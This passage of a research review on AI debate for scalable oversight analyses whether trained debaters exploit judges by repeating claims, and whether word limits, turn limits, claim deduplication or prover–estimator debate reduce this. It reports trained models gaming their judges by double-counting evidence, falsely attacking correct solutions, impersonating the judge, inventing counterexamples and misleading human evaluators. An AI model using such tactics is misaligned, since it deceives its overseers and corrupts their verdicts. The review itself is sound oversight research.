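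In response to a reader's question, Radhakrishnan says that the debater learned a stock phrase in the first experiments. When it had to defend the wrong answer, it always began by saying that the correct answer might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look supported the other one. The judge favored this opening whatever the question was about. This shows that training can find a tactic that works on every question and helps a debater defend false answers. However, the judge hears the phrase only once in each debate, so this is not repetition in the sense that matters here.

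The problem went away when Radhakrishnan trained the judge on the correct answers alongside the debater. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that keeps learning could in principle also learn to ignore repetition, if repetition is more common on the wrong side. This training requires questions with known answers, so it can't be done directly on the questions that debate is meant for. Developers would have to hope that the judge's resistance to repetition carried over from easier questions.

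In one of the transcripts that Radhakrishnan prints, the debater repeats a quote as if it described two different events, which would be hard for a judge to spot. The debate is about whether a character called Johnny is amused by Mrs Perkins. The debater quotes a line in which Johnny laughs and asks why she is going to Earth, then says he was laughing at a trick she plays with photographs. Two paragraphs later, it quotes the same line and says he was laughing at how she fooled some pirates. It concludes that Johnny was amused "on multiple occasions".

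The debater has presented one piece of evidence as if it were two. The quotation check passes it both times because the line is in the story. Johnny's amusement was the correct answer here, but the same method would work for a wrong one. It could also be more effective than openly repeating a claim, because the judge might not notice the repetition and so might not discount it. The transcript comes from the strongest debater, which combined training with picking the best of 16 speeches. There is no matching transcript from before training, so we can't tell whether the debater learned this from the judge.

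### When the opponent's only job is to object

Having an opponent doesn't always keep a model from relying on unsupported assertions. In a recent experiment with competition mathematics problems, researchers trained copies of a Qwen model as a proposer and a critic, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic. But in the version with four speeches, the judge began to reject many more correct solutions after about 50 training steps.

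The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly and repeatedly call it incomplete or inadequate. In the version with four speeches, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. This resembles the stock phrase that Claude 2 learned, which also concedes the point and then reverses it. A stronger judge was also affected, but more slowly.

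This is probably the closest published example of training that led a model to repeat a false claim to a judge in a debate. When the solution is correct, the critic falsely claims several times that it is inadequate. But the researchers did not separate the effect of repetition from the effects of the emotive language and having the last word. They also did not report how often the critic restated its objections before and after training, and the results come from a single run of each version.

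Two differences from Arnesen and colleagues' debates may explain why this opponent didn't help. First, the critic always gained when the judge rejected the solution, so it never had to defend one. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters argued for both answers to each question, so a tactic was consistently rewarded only if it worked for either side. Second, the judge could not easily tell who had the better evidence. In the reading debates, the system marked genuine quotations, so the judge could see which debater had them. A weak judge has no such signal that a proof is correct, so a confident objection might seem just as good. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, whose critiques grew ever longer, were also working on mathematics problems and had the same incentive to object.

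### When people judge the trained model

None of these experiments tested whether the trained models' tactics would work on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this without a debate. They trained models against automatic stand-ins for human judgement and then asked people to evaluate the models' outputs.

For the reading questions, Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for it, with no opponent. One version was trained with a reward model, which had itself been trained to predict the human verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues. Arnesen and colleagues also used these verdicts as part of their judge's training data. Another version was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Wen and colleagues then gave 35 evaluators three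 minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. Unlike a debate judge, the evaluators could look at the story, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision.

In a separate experiment, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The table shows what changed after training. A false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts.

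| Task and source of reward | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The models' answers became barely more accurate, so evaluators were approving more of them without good reason. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They also became more confident when they accepted wrong answers. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

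Wen and colleagues report that the reading model misled people by picking out favourable evidence or inventing it, making arguments that were consistent but untrue, and using subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to use but failed on harder cases. It also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its programs became harder to read. All these tactics would help a debater defend a false answer, and some would leave less room in a speech for repetition.

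The programming model learned these habits from a proxy for human judgement. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person would, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63 between two people. Training the model on it still made people much worse at recognising incorrect programs, because the reward, like people's own checks, depended on only a few simple tests.

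This makes the consultant's copying more worrying than it would be if models could learn to fool only AI judges. However, the consultant's results under the two AI judges were only weakly correlated, which is a reason to doubt that everything it learned would transfer. Wen and colleagues show that some persuasive habits do transfer, but copying a whole speech may not be one of them. A person is likely to notice a repeated speech but may miss a fabricated quotation when they have three minutes to check it.

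### What an opponent seems to change

The evidence suggests that an opponent is most useful when it gives the judge something recognisably better to compare with a repeated claim. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters had access to quotations that the judge could trust, and they learned in training to use more of them. Their consultant had the same quotations but learned to use fewer and repeat them. The mathematics critic also faced an opponent, but the judge was too weak to see that a correct solution answered the critic's objections.

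If this is right, repetition should be more dangerous in debates about subjects where the judge can't recognise good evidence, even if both debaters are equally capable. It should also be more dangerous when one side has little evidence, since the judge would then favour whoever sounds more certain. A developer could not rule out the problem by testing debaters only on reading questions.

We don't know how often trained debaters restated claims after a rebuttal, or whether they did so more when their answer was false, which weakens the case for an opponent. The 98% figure for the consultant mixes true and false answers, and counts a repeated quotation the same way whether or not the consultant drew a false conclusion from it. A debater could also stop repeating quotations while still repeating the conclusion, as both sides did in the debate about Mrs Perkins. Even with a complete count, we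 wouldn't know whether these restatements would persuade a person, because only other models judged these trained debaters.

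## Do limits on turns and words reduce the payoff from repetition?

A word limit makes repetition less attractive to a debater that still has good arguments, because each restatement leaves less room for them. It has much less effect on a debater that has run out of arguments. A turn limit leaves fewer chances to restate a claim but also fewer chances to reply, so its effect depends on who speaks last. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, word limits stopped critics from winning almost every debate, but nobody has shown that those critics were winning by repetition.

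### What a word limit displaces

In the simple model where the judge adds up arguments, a word limit sets the number of slots each side has. Suppose again that the true side has points worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, while the false side has one striking claim worth 0.8 and two weak points worth 0.1 and 0.05. The table shows how often the true side wins under different limits if both sides use their slots as well as they can. As before, *r* is the degree to which the judge counts a restatement as new evidence, and repeating a claim doesn't reduce a debater's credibility.

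| Slots per side | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 54.5% | 42.6% |
| 5 | 58.7% | 52.5% | 37.8% |
| 8 | 58.7% | 49.5% | 31.0% |

If the judge ignores restatements, a tight limit only does harm, because it keeps the side with more good points from making them all. At *r* = 0.2, the true side does best with three slots, one for each of its points. Both sides fill any further slots with repeats, and the claim the false side repeats is stronger than the true side's.

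The best limit therefore leaves an honest debater just enough room to make each point once. A designer will rarely know how much room that is, and it will vary by question.

Setting the limit too low can hurt the true side more than repetition does. If the false side's points are worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 instead, it repeats its best point when it has three slots and *r* is 0.2, and the true side wins 57.0% of the time. With two slots, the false side no longer gains by repeating itself, but the true side wins only 52.5% of the time because it has no room for its third point.

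### What a turn limit removes

A turn limit affects the two sides differently, depending on the order in which they speak.

| Order of speeches | Can the first speaker restate a claim after a reply? | Can the second? | Whose last speech goes unanswered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | No | No | B's |
| A, B, A | Once | No | A's |
| A, B, A, B | Once | Once | B's |
| Two rounds, both speaking at once | Once | Once | Both |

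The ferry debate has four speeches, and Debater A goes first. Cutting the last speech would help A, because A's restatement of the overloading claim would be the last thing the judge read and B could not object to it. Cutting the last two would hurt A, because it could not repeat the claim after hearing the passenger count.

The order of speeches matters just as much. If the dishonest debater spoke second in a debate of two speeches, its opponent could not answer its false claim. Speaking last could explain why rhetorical techniques seemed to help the second speaker more in Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories.

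### Word limits in training

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The model wrote solutions in one role and criticised them in the other. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

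The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques. A critic that went over the limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. There was no word limit on solutions or on the private reasoning that each debater did before speaking.

In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the accuracy of the solutions collapsed in the preliminary runs without a limit, where the critic's long speeches won almost every debate. With the limits, training was stable. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on new problems.

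| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique with a word limit | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that accuracy then stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one, while the judge's scores kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training, so a stable result is more useful than two extra points.

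The experiment doesn't measure the effect of word limits precisely. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for the runs without limits, and they also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable. They pooled the results from the three limits because accuracy was similar. At 150 words, however, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. Training may therefore become unstable not far above 150 words, at least with this judge.

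Another of their results suggests that a limit has to apply to every question. They repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers then did much better on the training problems than on new ones. For a model rewarded by the judge, the difference in reward was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the judge makes the same mistakes on every question. They warn that a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could have a large effect. If so, long critiques on just a few questions might teach a critic to exploit verbosity bias.

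### Were the long critiques repetitive?

Kenton and colleagues print no critique from the runs without a word limit, and they don't describe what filled the longer speeches.

Kenton and colleagues' clearest example of repetition comes from a solver with no critic and no word limit. The problem asks in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The solver gives the wrong answer, 128, more than ten times. Between these statements it writes approving remarks in the names of the judge and an absent critic, such as "Simple & correct." The judge accepts the answer, which they attribute to a flawed shortcut and to the solver's confident tone. They didn't test whether the judge would have accepted the answer if the solver had given it only once.

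By the time training without a critic was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions impersonated the judge or a critic. Kenton and colleagues report that solvers in debates did not develop the same habits. Neither group had a word limit, so having an opponent seems to have prevented this behaviour.

A word limit can't rule out repetition, because restating a claim takes few words. In one debate, the critic attacked a correct solution in about 80 words and still made the same charge twice, saying at the start that the solver's use of a condition was contradictory and near the end that the solver contradicted her own logic. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

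Honest critics repeat themselves too. In another debate, the critic correctly points out that a solution relies on an impossible value. In about 70 words, it says twice that the value is impossible and twice that the solution is incorrect. The decisive point, that a certain equation has only one real root at that value, takes one sentence. Under a 50-word limit, this critic could have dropped the restatements and kept that point, which is how a word limit should affect a debater with a substantive argument.

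### What word limits cost

Other errors are harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues accept that their limits stop the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even when a longer explanation might help the judge. In their blog post, they add that the judge could then miss subtle flaws in solutions. The limits disadvantage the side that has to explain something, because a bare claim like "the solution is wrong" fits within any limit.

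Private reasoning reduces this problem. Their critic could search for an error at any length and then report only what it had found, whereas a critic without private reasoning has to search in front of the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. Its critics often proposed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had grown suspicious. A tight word limit would have ended some of those searches before the critic found the real flaw.

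Limits on the solution itself seem to do more harm. In a version of the experiment without a critic, Kenton and colleagues had the solver write numbered steps with a character limit on each. They hoped the judge would find short steps easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. The experiment changed the format as well as the length, so the length limit may not have caused the lower accuracy.

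### Do extra turns help?

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the solver answer the critic. With their normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Over training, this judge stayed most accurate when the solver could reply, less accurate with only a critique, and least accurate with no critic. The solutions' accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique.

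The speeches got worse. The solver answered the critic's fabrications with accusations in bold text and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate this because they keep only the solver's first speech when they deploy the model. In their blog post, they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible regardless of the facts, and say the debate can work correctly even if the critic lies. A developer who wants people to read the whole debate would still have reason to worry.

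Honest debaters can also repeat themselves in rebuttals. In one of the printed debates with the weakened judge, the critic vaguely questions a correct step in the solution. The solver only repeats the step and calls the objection baseless, but the judge reaches the right verdict. A turn limit would have removed this repetition along with any dishonest ones.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment tested extra turns by choosing among speeches instead of training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct. The 28 questions included programming problems, puzzles with coloured grids, and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

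On the programming problems, when the judge saw no critique, choosing the solutions it scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped with the grid puzzles. With the Lean proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, even though the solver persuaded the judge more often.

More turns also mean more text and more computation. To control for this, Arcadia Alignment gave the solver extra thinking, up to the combined length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming and grid puzzles, while extra thinking did better on Lean. The gains on the first two tasks therefore did not come only from computation, but the control doesn't show how the judge would react to an equally long debate full of restatements.

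Arcadia Alignment also prints two critiques of the same incorrect program. In both, the critic says several times that the program's formula must be wrong. In the weaker critique, the critic tries several small cases and concludes each time that the formula happens to match. After reading it, the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In the stronger critique, the critic claims that the correct answer in one small case is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

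The correct answer in that case is 5, so the formula is wrong, but so is the critic's arithmetic. In this pair of speeches, which is only one example, a specific number that the judge didn't check properly swayed it much more than restating the conclusion did. A debater trained with this judge might learn to invent counterexamples before it learned to repeat itself.

Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from later speeches. On programming problems and grid puzzles, they compared judges who saw only an answer and the critic's first response with judges who also read the rebuttals. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, the two kinds of judge agreed on 94% to 99% of verdicts. On 976 programming problems, for example, one judge scored 0.846 without rebuttals and 0.833 with them, where 1 means it judged every answer correctly. With simpler instructions, the judge scored 0.847 either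 way.

In the other two pairs, debate did not help, with or without rebuttals. But rebuttals did make the judges more likely to have checked the answer themselves when they reached a correct verdict. One judge had done so in 31% of its correct verdicts with rebuttals and 16% without, and the other in 53% and 25%. Cutting turns might therefore make a weak judge check less, even if its accuracy stays the same.

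There is less evidence about people. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in which people debated questions about long reading passages. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved judges' accuracy. In a later experiment by Michael and colleagues, debates between human experts did improve accuracy, but those judges could not read the passage, so the number of turns may not explain the difference.

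### Why the results differ

These results are easier to reconcile if a rebuttal helps mainly when the previous speech was misleading. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer and did not train it to win. When the critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a bad answer rather than made up an objection to a good one, so the proposer had few false objections to rebut.

Arcadia Alignment told its critics never to concede, so they attacked even correct solutions. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to do the same from their rewards. In both cases, a solver with a correct solution had an attack to rebut. A capable judge could often tell that the attack was wrong without a rebuttal, which would explain why the rebuttal helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but not their normal one.

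The Lean result fits less well. The solver's rebuttal may have persuaded the judge because the judge could not tell whether a proof would pass the computer's check. If so, the last word helps whichever side has it when the judge can't check that side's claims, and it helps a correct solver no more than an incorrect one.

Who speaks last may matter more than the number of speeches. In the Qwen experiment, the critic waited until the last of four speeches to denounce the solution, and the judge began to reject more correct solutions. In Kenton and colleagues' version with three speeches, the solver spoke last and its solutions improved. The two experiments used different models, problems and training methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

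Experiments with untrained debaters may also understate the risk of extra turns. Elasky and colleagues point out that their results don't measure the value of rebuttals during training, which could be higher. It could also be lower, because a debater in training can learn to exploit its last speech. Arcadia Alignment's method has a similar weakness. It chooses the best speeches for each question separately, so it can't detect a habit, such as repetition, that a model learns on some questions and applies to all of them.

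With an attentive human judge, making a claim in all three rounds instead of once probably gives a debater an advantage of about two percentage points. Cutting the debate to one round would remove most of that advantage, but also every reply. In Arnesen and colleagues' study of trained debaters, the judge was as accurate with one speech from each side as with two, which suggests that losing the replies need not reduce accuracy much. Accuracy would fall more if one side had learned to make false accusations in its only speech.

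### Limits that would fall harder on repetition

Debater A's second speech about the ferry only restates the overloading claim and is 14 words long. It would fit ten times into a 150-word speech and three times into a 50-word one. The shorter limit removes seven of the ten repeats, but probably less than 70% of their effect, because the first few repeats of a claim influence people most.

An ordinary word limit doesn't penalize words that stay within it, so a debater with nothing left to say loses nothing by filling its remaining space with restatements. The penalty that Kenton and colleagues used has this weakness because it applied only to words over the limit.

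A small penalty for each word would remove the payoff from repetition. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a 14-word restatement raises the chance of winning by two percentage points. The restatement then adds about 0.0014 per word to the expected reward, so with any larger penalty per word, making it would lower the debater's expected reward. At a penalty just above that level, a 40-word argument would still be worth making if it raised the chance of winning by more than about six points. An honest debater with strong evidence would therefore keep most of its speech, but a debater that could only repeat its claim would do better to stop.

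Nobody seems to have tested such a charge on debaters. It could encourage short, confident assertions instead of explanations, and it would work badly if repetition were very persuasive. If the same restatement raised the chance of winning by ten percentage points, the charge would have to be five times as high to deter it, and a 40-word argument would then have to raise the chance of winning by almost 29 points to be worth making.

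## Can a protocol stop a repeated claim from being counted twice?

A developer could remove most of what debaters gain from repetition by merging restated claims before the judge reads them, but only if the merging tool rarely misses one. Current language models don't seem reliable enough for this. No published debate experiment appears to have merged repeated claims or reduced a debater's reward for repeating itself. In some other protocols, the judge rules on one narrow claim instead of a whole debate, so debaters can gain little by repeating themselves. However, nobody has yet successfully trained models with the most promising of these protocols.

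### How claim deduplication works

Claim deduplication means merging restatements so that the judge sees each claim once. A tool, most likely a language model, splits every speech into separate claims and groups those with the same meaning. It then writes one entry for each group, listing the debater's evidence and the opponent's replies. The judge reads these entries instead of the transcript or alongside it.

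Comparing claims is the hard step. *DecomposeRL* (2026) describes a way to remove duplicates from a set of claims used to train fact-checking models. The first pass measures word overlap, which is the number of words two claims share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two claims. It drops a claim if its overlap with another is at least 0.7. "The ferry sank because it was overloaded" and "There were too many people aboard, and that is why the ferry went down" share two of 19 distinct words, so their overlap is about 0.11 and both would stay. A second pass therefore compares meanings, using a model that turns each claim into a list of numbers. It keeps the first claim and drops later ones with similar numbers.

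Dropping later claims would be too crude for a debate, because a restatement can come with new evidence. Suppose the ferry debate runs to six turns, and the first four are as before. In the fifth, Debater A says, "The ferry was carrying more than it could bear. Its licence assumes calm water, and there was a swell that night. With that load, it was bound to go down." Debater B replies that the report describes the sea as flat.

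A has made the overloading claim four times: once in the first turn, once in the third and twice in the fifth. A good tool would merge these into one entry and keep the new argument about the swell.

| Part of the entry | What the judge reads | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim | The ferry sank because it was overloaded. | 1, 3, 5 |
| A's support | The report says that the upper deck was crowded. | 1 |
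| A's support | The licence assumes calm water, and there was a swell. | 5 |
| B's reply | Passengers had gone up to look at the harbour lights. | 2 |
| B's reply | The report counts 212 people aboard, and the licence allows 300. | 2, 4 |
| B's reply | The report describes the sea as flat. | 6 |

In the simple model of a judge who adds up arguments, suppose that A's claim and B's passenger count are each worth 0.6, and that the judge gives each restatement a fifth of the original weight (*r* = 0.2). A's three restatements add 0.36 to A's total, and B's one repetition adds 0.12 to B's. If the judge would give A a 30% chance of being right after counting everything once, the repetition raises that to 35%, and the merged entry brings it back to 30%.

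The list also helps B. In the transcript, B had to use its fourth turn to point out that A had ignored the count of 212. A list would have shown the count without an answer.

### The text, the instructions or the reward

Merging changes the text that the judge reads. If the judge reads only the list, a restatement that the tool catches has no effect, however prone the judge is to double counting. If the judge also reads the transcript, they still see the claim four times, and the list can only remind them that it is one claim. That reminder may not be enough, because in the experiment with repeated comments about a dress, most people noticed the repetition and overcounted anyway.

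A developer can instead change the judge's instructions. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes a prompt that tells AI judges to identify each side's core arguments, track how they change over the debate, and note any that the other side never answered. A judge that followed this prompt would merge many of the repeated claims itself. But the rule about unanswered arguments needs care, because a judge might treat a restatement as a new argument and fault the opponent for not refuting it again.

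AI judges sometimes object to repetition without such a prompt. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), one of the ten most common criticisms that Llama-3.3-70B made of debate speeches was that the arguments were "somewhat repetitive". But a judge can object to repetition and still be swayed by it, and prompts have not worked well against this kind of bias in AI models.

Other experiments put the instruction in the debaters' prompt. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tells debaters they will lose points for "repeating arguments" and gain points for new ones. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which adapted its prompts from Khan and colleagues, includes a similar warning. These warnings don't change how the judge counts repeated claims, and a debater may learn to ignore them, as the consultant that copied its first speech did.

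Cutting the debater's reward makes repetition expensive but also leaves the judge as susceptible as before. The closest experiment comes from Han, Liu and You (2025), in *ToMAP*, who trained models with three billion parameters to persuade another model on controversial issues. The listener argued back, but no separate judge read the exchange. The researchers noticed that persuaders tended to repeat earlier turns, so they added a penalty for copying. If a share τ of a speech's eight-word sequences (strictly, sequences of eight tokens, which are words or parts of words) had appeared in the persuader's earlier turns, the penalty was

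0.1 × max(0, τ − 0.1).

The reward for persuasion ranged from −1 to 1, but a speech copied in full would lose only 0.09, and one with 12% overlap would lose 0.002. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the persuader became more repetitive late in training, with up to 12% overlap between consecutive turns, despite the penalty and a prompt telling it not to repeat or paraphrase itself. The penalty can't detect paraphrases, such as A's second speech about the ferry, which shares no eight consecutive words with its first.

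Han and colleagues got better results by giving the persuader three objections that the listener might hold, with an estimate of how much the listener agreed with each. Persuaders trained this way kept their arguments varied throughout. Against the listener used in training, the version built on Qwen2.5 moved agreement by 19.2 points on average, compared with 14.7 for ordinary training. In the simple model, the objections gave the persuader a better alternative to repeating itself. This fits the suspicion that the copying consultant had nothing else to respond to. Supplying objections doesn't make a persuader more honest, because the extra arguments can be false too.

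Penalizing restatements should deter them if the penalty is larger than the gain, but Debater B would also be penalized for repeating the passenger count or for explaining a point that the judge seemed to have missed.

Human institutions have similar rules. Under the standing orders of the House of Commons, the Speaker can order a member who persists in "tedious repetition" to stop speaking, but only after the House has heard the repetition. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is closer to merging, because it lets a trial judge keep relevant evidence from the jury if the harm from needlessly cumulative evidence substantially outweighs its value. Under both rules, a person decides when repetition is excessive, whereas debate training would need a tool to decide this thousands of times.

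### How well models match claims

The highest published accuracy, 96.9%, looks good enough for the task. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025), in *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, tested two small models on 1,000 pairs of claims, half of which matched, and got this result with the best combination of model and prompt. Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt, ranging from 61% to 94% for the Llama model across prompts that it or other language models had written.

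If the six speeches in a debate contain 20 claims in total, there are 190 pairs to compare, and 96.9% accuracy would still get about six of them wrong. The pairs might also be harder to compare than those in the test, because all the claims in a debate are about the same subject.

The test also defined a match differently. Two claims matched if a fact-checker could settle both with the same evidence, so even contradictory claims could match. One matching pair was a claim that the series *Friends* would stay on Netflix in 2019 and a claim that it would leave after 2018. By this standard, "the ferry was overloaded" matches "the ferry had 212 people aboard and a licence for 300", and a tool that merged them would combine the two sides' cases.

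Key point analysis comes closer to what a debate needs. It sorts a large set of arguments into groups, summarises each group in a sentence (the key point), and counts the arguments in each group. In *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, Shi and Cocarascu (2026) asked people to check the groups in a standard dataset. Only 68% of the arguments the dataset assigned to a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% for groups made by the model Qwen3-235B. The dataset's key points also overlapped. People judged that 52.5% of them were enough to cover all the distinct ideas, compared with 95.2% of the model's.

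The model did better than the dataset, but it still put about one argument in seven in the wrong group. Only three annotators checked the groups, each covering one topic. Key point analysis reports the size of each group to show how many people gave that reason. In a debate, the same speaker makes all the restatements, so showing the judge a list with a claim marked "made four times" could bring back the bias the list was meant to remove.

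The most demanding test of recent models gives a much worse result. Fettach and De Bie also scored the six models in their news test on restated claims alone. The models had to group the passages that made the same claim, and a group counted as correct if its text overlapped enough with a group that people had marked. Even with ten annotated articles as examples, the models averaged 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.89 at detecting whether an article restated any claim, but 45 of the 50 articles did, so answering yes every time would have scored well. The articles averaged about 750 words, roughly the length of a six-turn debate. The models had only a one-line definition of what to look for, and fuller instructions might help.

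### What matching errors would cost

In the earlier worked example, the false side can either restate a claim worth 0.6 or use a spare point worth 0.05. Suppose the judge gives a restatement no weight if the tool catches it, and a fifth of the claim's original weight, or 0.12, if the tool misses it. Restating is then worth more on average than the spare point if the tool misses more than 42% of restatements.

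A judge who reads a deduplicated list has good reason to think that separate entries are separate arguments, so the judge might count a missed restatement as a full new argument. Restating claims would then benefit a debater once the deduplication tool missed more than about 8% of restatements, and each one it missed would do more harm than the same sentence does in an ordinary transcript.

Training would push the debater towards whatever wording the tool misses. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) describes the models commonly used to represent claims as numbers as brittle when users edit a claim's wording. A debater could also add a trivial detail each time. *CLIPPER* (2025) includes a prompt for finding duplicate facts "even if worded differently". Its example treats "Jim worked hard, so he got a promotion" and "Jim's hard work paid off, and he was promoted" as duplicates, but leaves out "Jim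 worked hard, so he received praise from his boss, who promoted him", presumably because the praise is new. If a debater learned to add such details, the tool's accuracy on ordinary text would be a poor guide to its accuracy on that debater's speeches.

Splitting a claim would be harder to catch than rewording it. Debater A might argue that the crew let too many people board, that the ferry sat too low in the water, and that passengers had no room to move. These are different claims, but A's only evidence for each is the crowded deck. The tool could group them by the evidence that would settle them, as fact-checkers do, as long as it only compared claims by the same debater.

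A tool that merges claims too readily instead counts separate reasons as one. One of the annotators who checked Shi and Cocarascu's dataset merged several reasons for mandatory childhood vaccination, including that vaccination is necessary to protect others, under "Child vaccination saves lives". Protecting others is arguably a separate reason, and an important one when the question is whether to make vaccination mandatory.

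A wrong merge can hurt the honest debater more than repetition does. The true side in the worked example has points worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If the tool merged the 0.4 point into the 0.6 point and the judge gave no extra credit for it, the true side's chance of winning would fall from 58.7% to 48.8%. At *r* = 0.2, the false side's repetition lowered that chance by only 1.7 percentage points. Merging would therefore do more harm than good if the tool made this mistake in more than about one debate in six. The harm would be smaller if some wrong merges affected the false side instead, or if the judge gave credit for the evidence listed under the merged claim.

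Until matching improves, a developer would do better to show the list beside the transcript, with each entry linked to the speeches it came from. This removes less double counting but lets the judge notice a bad merge.

### Following one claim to the end

In recursive debate, the judge doesn't have to add up arguments. One debater breaks its answer into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and the first debater breaks that one down. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. The debate about prime numbers, in which Alice had to keep dividing a range, has this form.

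Debater A would have to split the overloading claim into "the ferry's limit was 300" and "more than 300 people were aboard". B would dispute the number aboard, A would have to give a number for each deck, and B would pick a deck where A's number was wrong. The judge would then check one line of the passenger count. Repeating that the ferry was overloaded would not help A, because the judge rules only on the number for that deck.

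A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts that nobody can check, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime. But a dishonest debater can claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, which may be infeasible.

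An opponent who can only guess will rarely find the flaw. With three steps and ten subclaims at each, random guesses would reach it in one debate out of 1,000, so a dishonest debater could win without repeating anything.

### Putting a probability on each subclaim

Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose as a solution, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. A prover breaks its answer into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that they are true. The prover then picks a subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. Leaving aside a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in each round is

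*s*(*z* − *p*).

Here *p* is the estimator's probability for the claim being examined, and *s* is the prover's bet on whether *p* is off: 1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. *z* is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't, according to the estimator's answers about the next set of subclaims. In the last round, the judge's answer determines *z* instead. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

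If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't gain much from these estimates because it can't find a subclaim where the estimate is far off, so the estimator no longer loses just because it can't locate the flaw.

This protocol should also discourage double counting. If the estimator raises its probability for a claim because the prover restated it, the estimate becomes too high, and the prover can profit by betting against it. Training therefore gives the estimator, unlike an ordinary debate judge, a reason to ignore repetition.

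The prover could still list one claim several times as separate subclaims. Suppose its answer is right if at least one of three subclaims is true, and each has a 30% chance of being true. The answer has a 66% chance of being right if the subclaims are independent, but only a 30% chance if they are three wordings of the same claim. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, so it can account for the three being either all true or all false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, so the protocol is practical only with a few subclaims per round.

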